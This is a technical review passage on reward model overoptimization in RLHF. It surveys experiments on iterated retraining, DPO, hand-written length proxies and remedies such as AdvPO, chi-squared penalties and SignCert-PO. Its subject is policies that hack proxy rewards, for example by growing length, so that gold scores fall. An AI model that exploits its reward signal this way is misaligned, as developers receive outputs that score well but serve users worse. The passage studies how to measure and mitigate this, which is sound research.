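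If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$, each covers $d/k$ and adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$ to the gold score. The total is

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single run over the same distance. With the invented values used earlier, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a single run peaks at 0.82 where $d = 2.72$. Two rounds over that distance give 1.38, and four give 1.95. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so retraining does not recover the part of the shortfall that Gao and colleagues attribute to random noise in the proxy.

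The formula can't hold for every $k$, because $\log k$ grows without bound. For normally distributed gold scores with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at distance $d$ can gain more than $1.41d$, and the gain in the example would exceed that limit after about 40 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the law to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not know at what distance. Rounds can also be too long. In the example, a round of 100 nats lowers the gold score by 0.91, and four such rounds lower it by 3.6.

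In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated rounds of RLHF with AlpacaFarm's gold model and a small Pythia policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model from the same 70-million-parameter base model. They repeated some settings with a 160-million-parameter base model. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the KL penalty did little to keep PPO from overoptimizing.

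They compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the proxy | Latest pairs; all pairs so far; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All pairs so far did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | Latest proxy; mean or minimum of all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller proxies; with the larger ones, the mean and minimum came close to pooling the data |
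| Starting policy | Initial policy; latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | The initial policy did best and the latest policy worst |

When the data were pooled and the policy was restarted from the initial one, each round raised the gold score at a given KL and narrowed the gap between the gold and proxy scores. The improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL under all three ways of combining the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that the gains "inherently diminish", but four rounds in one testbed are not enough to establish that.

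Pooling gave the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000. OpenAI's proxies had barely beaten chance below about 2,000, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data rather than its freshness. A proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons of the initial policy's responses would have separated the two explanations, but none of the settings included one. Fresh responses seem to help by themselves, since proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Pooling probably also helps because the data cover both the responses a restarted policy gives at first and those it gives later.

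Because average scores can hide some of the remaining errors, Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At high KL, the distributions moved apart again in every round, fastest in the first. This test ignores which response got which score, so two models that rank responses in opposite orders can have identical score distributions.

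Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized in the first and second rounds, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same data sampling method, so the difference came from the starting point. The researchers attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of entropy. After long optimization, the policy's responses vary little, which leaves PPO few alternatives to reinforce. Blending weights led to steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

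These results neither confirm nor refute the $\beta d\log k$ prediction, which Wolf and colleagues did not fit to their data. The prediction describes a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point, but their best policies returned to that point each round. The continued policies match the prediction's assumptions better, but their first rounds ran far past the peak gold score, where the formula also predicts losses. A fairer test would stop each round before the gold score falls.

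### Retraining without new labels, and its risks

New labels are the expensive part of repeated rounds when people supply them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the proxy on the old ones. They point out that even unlimited labels for the initial policy's responses may not be enough. A proxy that can't match the gold model everywhere has to compromise, and the best compromise for the initial policy's responses is generally not the best for a later policy's. Their method gives each old pair the weight

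$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more.

One experiment tested a method that retrains the proxy reward model, using Reddit summaries, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, and 73.6% of the time after training in which the proxy was retrained twice.

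The weights may explain little of this gain. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which shrinks a billionfold difference between weights to about 2%. They also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy at each retraining. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7%.

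Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining a proxy can reinforce its errors, because the policy's outputs determine what the next proxy learns from. In their small simulations with a known true reward, this was most likely when the proxy was too simple to represent that reward. Their remedy adjusts a response's reward by the amount that training on the response would change its score. The simplest practical version uses the difference between the scores from the proxy's two latest versions, so a response whose score is falling as the proxy learns gets a lower reward.

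They also tried the idea on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. A frozen Llama model of the same size labeled the pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions. The corrected policy beat an ordinarily retrained one in 54.6% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A version that had access to the labeler while choosing responses won 63.2%. The test compares only final policies, so it doesn't show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse over time. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining helped, but they kept the old labels and restarted the policy in their best runs, both of which should weaken such a feedback loop.

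### The reward inside the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula given earlier for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta$ now standing for the penalty coefficient. That policy multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

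$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. The usual reward model loss then becomes a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

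The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. Their implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities fell by 20 and 30, although both responses would be far less likely.

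DPO's implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so for a given $\beta$ this average can rise only if the policy moves further from the reference. This proxy also changes whenever the policy does, whereas in the original setup researchers can optimize harder and harder against a fixed proxy. A rising proxy score alongside a falling gold score therefore means much less with DPO, and researchers are left to measure whether quality falls as KL grows.

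The DPO paper left open how overoptimization would appear under DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues investigated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each size, they used three losses and seven values of $\beta$, which led to different amounts of KL. The losses were DPO's; IPO, a quadratic loss that is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by a fixed margin; and SLiC, a hinge loss that stops pushing the rewards apart once they differ by that margin.

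Humans labeled the comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each policy's summaries against those in the dataset. The experiment therefore has no gold model to do both the labeling and the final scoring. A falling win rate may mean that the policy learned the labelers' preferences badly, or that it learned them well but moved to responses on which GPT-4 Turbo and the labelers disagree. The evaluation used only 256 prompts, so each policy's win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

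The win rate rose and then fell with KL under all three losses. Policies with a small $\beta$ often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse as their KL grew. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL for a given $\beta$ and overoptimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO penalizes reward gaps that are too large as well as too small, which may be why it limited KL better than the other losses.

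Gao and colleagues had found that the proxy's size affected overoptimization but the policy's size hardly did. This is compatible with the DPO result because a DPO policy is its own proxy, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often the implicit reward picked the preferred response and how good the policy's summaries were. Earlier experiments had also found accuracy on comparisons to be a poor guide.

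As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates much better than a quadratic curve in KL did. But a quadratic curve in the square root of KL, the form OpenAI found for best-of-*n*, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a curve that rises and then falls with the square root of KL, but they don't favor either of OpenAI's two formulas.

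Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison that favors A over B and one that favors B over A. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, every policy that keeps their probabilities equal minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy gives nearly all its probability to C, which does not appear in the data. An ordinary reward model can also give C the wrong score, but PPO has to sample C before it can reinforce it. With DPO, the probability of C can rise even if the policy never generates C in training.

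Ackermann and colleagues also trained DPO in a proper gold-model setup, where the same model labeled the pairs and scored the policies. DPO again got worse with longer training, so the decline doesn't require a mismatch between the labeling and scoring models. If longer training repeated the same pairs, ordinary overfitting could also have contributed. DPO did better than PPO with few comparisons but worse with many.

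In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also tried reweighting the preference pairs in this setup. They report that it reduces overoptimization most when the KL constraint is weak, which is where the problem is worst.

### Hand-written proxies

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) replaced the learned proxy with simple formulas. Their gold model, Starling-RM-34B, scored the policies on 805 prompts every 500 PPO steps but did not label any training data. The policies were 7-billion-parameter models trained on prompts from either Anthropic's dialogue dataset or AlpacaFarm.

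The first reward formula was the number of words divided by 100. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the 5,000-step run, while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study found that a reward for length alone worked well, but its training lasted at most 400 steps. Kim and Seo suspect that this covered only the early improvement.

They then added features one at a time, multiplying length first by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and then by a measure of how closely the response matched the question's topic. The last version used this product only for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it replaced length and topic match with similarity to a reference answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the proxy and gold scores over the course of training, and the average length of responses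 from the policies trained on Anthropic's prompts.

| Proxy | Correlation, Anthropic prompts | Correlation, AlpacaFarm prompts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 |
| Length and non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 |
| Length, non-repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 |
| Separate rewards for open and closed questions | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 |

Responses averaged 126 tokens from the initial policy and 220 from a policy optimized directly for the gold model. Each correlation comes from only about ten evaluations of one run, so a value near 1 shows little more than that both scores rose throughout. When Kim and Seo extended the last version to 10,000 steps with other models, the gold score leveled off and fluctuated.

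The length experiment shows that gold reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy is a fixed formula rather than a learned model. A formula has no training labels, so label noise, too little data or an unlucky seed can't explain the failure. The proxy only has to omit something that the gold model rewards or penalizes. More gold-labeled data would help a learned proxy capture the missing features, but it can't change a fixed formula.

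The successful formulas mainly show what this gold model rewards. They also depend on it more than they seem to, because the researchers kept adding features until the gold score stopped falling, so gold scores influenced the proxy through the researchers' choices instead of through labels.

Accuracy on comparisons was again a poor predictor of optimization results. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, the formula with length, non-repetition and relevance picked the preferred response only 45% of the time, which is below chance. Optimizing it still raised the gold score. RewardBench includes safety and reasoning questions that the formula was never meant for, but even so, a proxy that ranks arbitrary pairs badly can still improve a particular policy.

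Kim and Seo also optimized a policy directly for the gold model, which by the experiment's definition can't be overoptimization. With GPT-4 as judge, this policy had the highest win rate on AlpacaFarm, 44%, compared with 37% for the policy trained with the last hand-written formula. But its score on a collection of standard language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3, while the formula-trained policy's score stayed at 34.9. The formula had an advantage because it used reference answers during training, and the language-task metric, which measures overlap with reference texts, may penalize long answers. Still, anyone who looked only at the gold score would miss a drop of this size.

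## Other remedies tested against gold models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have also proposed remedies that work with a single reward model. Some limit the reward, some estimate how far each score can be trusted, and others change the reward model's training or replace the KL penalty. Several finish training with much higher gold scores than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the difference is much smaller if ordinary training can stop when its gold score peaks.

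### Limiting the reward

If a proxy score is informative only up to some value, a developer can stop rewarding increases beyond it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two proxies: METEOR, an automatic score for similarity to a reference reply, and a classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference. Their true score was an average of other automatic metrics for the quality and variety of the wording, not the output of a gold reward model.

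They first ran PPO on each proxy without a KL penalty and noted where the true score peaked. Because the two proxies are correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two separate peaks, so they fitted a surface to all the runs and used its maximum. They then trained new policies to stay as close as possible to the initial policy while each proxy's average score $R_i$ reached its target $\theta_i$. In practice, the policy maximizes

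$$-D_{\text{KL}} + \sum_i \mu_i\,(R_i - \theta_i),$$

where each weight $\mu_i$ rises while the score is below its target and falls once the score is above it. Over five seeds, these policies ended with a higher true score than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was fair in one respect, since PPO got ten runs to tune its weights, as many as the researchers used to find the targets. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

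The method offers less when there is only one proxy. Dividing the objective by $\mu$ gives $R - D_{\text{KL}}/\mu$ plus a constant, which is the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The constraint then only selects the KL coefficient at which the policy settles on the target. If a KL penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, such a policy can at best end at the peak of the ordinary curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses this one-proxy version as a baseline. It sets the target by plotting the gold scores of several unpenalized PPO runs and taking the most cautious peak. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true objective.

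*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a simpler limit that needs no target. It replaces the score with the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats a reference response, $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$. Increasing the lead over the reference from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, but going from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. With a fixed reference for each prompt, the transformation doesn't change the ranking of responses, so it can help reinforcement learning but has no effect on best-of-*n*.

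### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

As in the multi-head models of Ahmed and colleagues, a reward model's score is usually a linear function of the embedding $e$, the list of numbers that its network computes for a response. The weights of that function come entirely from the preference data, so they are least reliable for embeddings unlike any in that data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure this with

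$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers every response in the reward model's training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the overall scale. Take embeddings with only two components, and suppose $M$ has the entries 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the training responses varied mostly along the first component. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of $0.05b$, and one with embedding (0, 1) has $0.5b$. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models the formula is a heuristic that has to be tested.

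The researchers tested the uncertainty estimate with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gold model and a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. It tracked the gap about as well as disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models did, and better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter ones. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models was negatively correlated with the gap.

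AdvPO, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, optimizes the policy against the worst weights that are still plausible given the preference data. Let $g$ be the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses. The worst-case weights lower the policy's average reward advantage over the references by $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$. Ensemble methods penalize each response for its own uncertainty, whereas AdvPO applies a single penalty based on the policy's average response. If half the responses differ from the references in one direction and half differ equally in the opposite direction, the differences cancel and the penalty is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty is less pessimistic than one applied to each response separately.

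In the gold-model experiment, PPO's gold score rose and then fell over 1,500 steps, while AdvPO stayed closer to the initial policy and kept a high gold score. The researchers then repeated the comparison with reward models trained on human preferences, using GPT-4 and human labelers to judge the responses. AdvPO beat PPO by 75% to 18% on Reddit summaries and by 31% to 20% on Anthropic's dialogue data, with ties making up the rest. It also beat an ensemble of three reward models of the same size, by 60% to 33% on the summaries and 29% to 22% on the dialogue data.

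Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries comes from its reference responses. When PPO used them too, the lead shrank to 55% against 39%. AdvPO without them lost to the full version by 17% to 74%. The uncertainty estimate also helps by itself, since applying it to each response separately, without references, beat PPO by 50% to 30%.

### Changing how the reward model is trained

Another approach is to train a reward model that is harder to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against an opponent that samples several responses and selects among them by their scores. The reward model must predict the labeled comparisons while giving low scores to the responses the opponent selects. If a response scores high only because nothing in the data contradicts it, training can lower that score without making any prediction worse.

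InfoRM, from 2024, changes what the reward model represents internally. It uses an information bottleneck, which in its general form maximizes

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $X$ is the text, $Y$ the preference label, $Z$ the model's internal representation and $I$ the information that one variable carries about another. The second term discourages the representation from retaining details that don't help to predict the label. This should remove incidental features, but a feature that labelers consistently favored, such as length, does help to predict the label and can therefore survive.

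The behavior-supported method (BSPO) regularizes the reward model and limits the policy to responses that could plausibly have come from the policy that generated the training data. Averaging the weights of several reward models takes less compute than any of these methods, but in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's repeated-rounds experiments it made little difference when the proxy reward models were small.

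### A chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues derive their penalty from the correlation $c$ between proxy and gold scores on the initial policy's responses. Measure both gains in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the initial policy. A policy that keeps the right-hand side above zero is certain to have improved.

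The guarantee covers only mild optimization. If the correlation is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the proxy score by 1.03 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 1.29, so the gold score must rise by at least 0.44. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.19 for best-of-16. For best-of-32 the bound is negative, although the gold score would rise by 1.66 if the proxy's errors were independent normal noise.

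A chi-squared divergence penalty discourages moves toward very rare responses more strongly than a KL penalty does. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two by training a language model against a small reward model and scoring it with a larger one. The median gold reward over five seeds was 16.37 for the initial policy and 9.16 after training with no penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL coefficient and 16.94 with the best chi-squared coefficient.

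Each penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them is 0.13, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so the experiment gives little evidence that either is better. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The theoretically recommended coefficient depends on $c$, but calculating $c$ requires gold scores. The researchers tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest gold reward.

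### Updates with an uncertain sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the policy update. Their baseline is Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, usually eight, and each response's *advantage* is its proxy score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If proxy error gives an advantage the wrong sign, the update makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

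A response's advantage can have the wrong sign because the proxy misjudged that response, or because a large error on another response shifted the group's average. Such errors become more common as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and proxy, the proxy's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses fell toward 50% during Dr.GRPO training.

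The method, called SignCert-PO, asks how much the proxy's output layer would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. Let $h_j$ be the embedding of response $j$, $\bar h$ the group's average embedding and $w$ the output weights. The advantage is then $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

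$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

An advantage's sign is fragile if the advantage is small or the response's embedding is far from the rest of the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives its worst-case value under changes of size up to $\epsilon$. The table shows an invented group of four responses with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from group average | $\Delta_j$ | Multiplier | New advantage |
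|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and typical | 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| High-scoring but unusual | 1.2 | 8 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.4 |
| Slightly below average | −0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.2 |
| Clearly bad | −1.8 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.9 |

Dr.GRPO would reinforce the unusual response most strongly, whereas SignCert-PO makes it less likely. When $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the multiplier is negative, so SignCert-PO reverses the update for a doubtful response rather than only reducing its weight. The method sets $\epsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen fraction $q$ of the $\Delta_j$ fall below it. With $q = 0.4$, it reverses 40% of the updates.

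The calculation uses numbers that the reward model already produces, so it adds almost no time. Changing only the output layer is a simplification that overestimates how robust a sign is to changes in the whole network, but it still ranks responses fairly well. For the initial policy's responses, the rank correlation between $\Delta_j$ and how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole proxy was 0.72.

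Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, using proxies the same size as the policies. The gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano, a generative judge, for the two larger ones, because the gold evaluator had to be more capable than the proxy. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold evaluator preferred to the reference at the end of training.

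| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
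| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but its margin over Dr.GRPO ranged from 39 points to below zero. On summaries with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, its 1.3-point lead was smaller than Dr.GRPO's standard deviation across seeds. On AlpacaFarm, Dr.GRPO ended below the initial policy, but SignCert-PO did not.

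With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, weighting responses only by the size of their advantage, not by how unusual they are, gave 54.3%, so about 85% of the method's 39-point gain comes from giving small advantages less weight. The method doesn't replace the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed with or without the method at a KL coefficient of 0.001. Retraining the proxy during optimization, with the off-policy correction of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, raised Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining the two remedies gave 62.3%. The runs with retraining used only one seed.

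### How the remedies were checked

| Remedy | Gold evaluator | Policy and proxy | Check by people or an unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward constraints (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Average of automatic text metrics | GPT-2 policy; METEOR and an intent classifier | None |
| AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaMA 13B reward model | 7B each | GPT-4 and human labelers, on policies trained with human preferences |
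| Chi-squared penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Reward model larger than the proxy | Language model policy; smaller reward model | None for language models; gains in four other simulated environments |
| Proxy retraining, as tested by Ono and colleagues | Skywork 8B reward model | 1B each | None |
| SignCert-PO (Ono and colleagues) | Skywork 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Policies 1B to 6.9B; proxies 1B to 3B | Gemma 3 27B, on the 1B policies |

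None of these experiments tested a remedy in a deployed system. AdvPO has the best outside evidence, because its researchers trained new policies on human preferences instead of only rescoring old ones.

### Choosing settings and stopping points by gold score

Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. They tried six values of $q$ for SignCert-PO, four settings for AdvPO and three for BSPO. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is, and trying more settings increases this bias, but the effect is small here. If all settings were equally good and each three-seed average had a standard error of 1.2 points, the best of six would exceed the true value by about 1.5 points and the best of three by about 1.

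The bigger problem is that the win rate depends heavily on $q$, and a setting that helps one model can hurt another. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the win rate was 20% at $q = 0.1$, no better than Dr.GRPO, and 60% at $q = 0.4$. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, $q = 0.1$ was best, and $q = 0.4$ gave 60%, about 7 points below Dr.GRPO.

Developers can tune settings with human judgments, at least coarsely. With 100 comparisons per setting, the 95% margin is about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish a 20% win rate from a 60% one. But a developer who can collect these judgments can also use them to choose the best of a few checkpoints from an ordinary run. With the Pythia policy, Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, whereas SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO's lead is 39 points at the end of training, but only about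 6 when the peaks are compared.

The remaining 6 points are a gain beyond what stopping training at the right time can provide. The method also stays near its peak, which is useful because a developer who checks rarely may miss the peak of an ordinary run. The end-of-training table combines these two separate benefits. The choice of stopping point can also reverse a ranking. DPO beats Dr.GRPO at the end of training, by 49.2% to 21.0%, but loses at the best checkpoint, by 52.3% to 55.8%.

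### Weak proxies and convenient noise

Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. This is a reasonable argument for some gap in size, but it doesn't show that a small proxy makes the same kinds of mistakes as a large one, or makes them as often. InstructGPT's reward model already had 6 billion parameters in 2022, twice as many as the largest proxy in Ono and colleagues' experiments.

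A remedy can help more when the proxy is weak. During ordinary training on summaries, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia proxy agreed with the gold model on only 53% of pairs, and SignCert-PO gained 39 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen proxy agreed on 66%, and SignCert-PO gained nothing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They show that the damage from optimizing a proxy can grow exponentially with the size of its errors, so the same proportional reduction in error can help much more when the proxy is bad.

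A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, also trained against a 1-billion-parameter proxy, reached 87.3% with Dr.GRPO and 89.0% with SignCert-PO. Most of SignCert-PO's gain had disappeared, even though the proxy was no larger. The gold evaluator was also different, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of policy size.

The result also depends on the amount of preference data. With ten times as many pairs for the small Pythia proxy, SignCert-PO still won, by 78% to 55%. With twenty times as many, Dr.GRPO reached 64% and SignCert-PO reached no more than 56% at any value of $q$. Ono and colleagues attribute the poor results with the largest datasets to overfitting. Yet at $q = 0.4$, the proxy trained on the most data agreed with the gold model on 69% of pairs during optimization, the highest figure in that series. The win rate was only 43%, so keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate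 is evidently not enough to make the policy good.

Artificial label noise can also favor a remedy. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues, for instance, helped much more with noisy labels than with clean ones. Randomly reversed labels tend to pull the proxy's scores together, which makes advantages small, and SignCert-PO treats small advantages as unreliable. A consistent human bias, such as always preferring longer answers, instead gives the favored answers large advantages with a stable sign, which the method leaves mostly intact. In the SignCert-PO experiments, the gold evaluator labeled the pairs directly, so the gains don't depend on added noise, but the experiments also don't show how the method would handle consistent human biases.

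### Do rankings carry over?

Defenders of gold-model tests can reply that a developer choosing between remedies needs only their order, not their absolute scores. If every method is tested with the same gold model, weak proxy and kind of tuning, these faults may shift all the results together and leave the order unchanged.

Some evidence supports this. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges ranked eleven systems almost exactly as people did. Ono and colleagues re-evaluated the Pythia policies using Gemma 3 27B as the judge, a model from a different family that had labeled none of the data.

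| Method | Skywork 8B (gold) | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 43.7 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 25.1 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 21.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 13.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 3.5 |

The order is the same, although Gemma preferred the human-written reference to SignCert-PO's summaries more than half the time. AdvPO also beat PPO both with a gold model and with human preferences.

The order is much less stable when the models change. With the same five methods, task and gold model, the rank correlation between the results for Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B is −0.1. On summaries, BSPO comes first with the 1.5B Qwen policy and last with the 3B one. The ensemble beat Dr.GRPO in both AlpacaFarm settings but lost to it in all four summary settings, whereas Coste and colleagues had reported consistent gains for ensembles. Part of the variation may come from implementation, because Ono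 and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own versions. Several entries also come from a single seed.

The optimizer may matter as well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence on two tasks and found that best-of-*n* came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A remedy tested only with reinforcement learning may therefore gain partly by helping an inefficient optimizer get more reward at the same KL, and that part of the gain would disappear with a better optimizer.

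The gold model's errors may also affect some methods more than others. A method that moves further from the initial policy has more opportunity to reach responses that the gold model overrates, so its gold score may be inflated relative to that of a method that stays closer. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a policy directly on their gold reward as an upper limit, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

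## Choosing the gold evaluator, 2022 to 2026

The results for every remedy depend on which model the researchers chose as the gold evaluator. The first experiments reused reward models from earlier projects. As policies and proxies improved, researchers turned to larger public reward models, commercial language models and averages of two models. Some also tested whether a different evaluator would have changed their conclusions.

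### What the job requires

A gold evaluator has to be more capable than the proxy. If the proxy could reproduce the gold scores exactly, there would be no overoptimization to study. Researchers usually judge capability by size. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, for example, cites the large difference in size between its 7-billion-parameter gold model and its proxies to justify using the gold model in place of human labelers. This difference makes it likely that the proxy misses something the gold model captures, but it doesn't show that the gold model's scores match human judgments.

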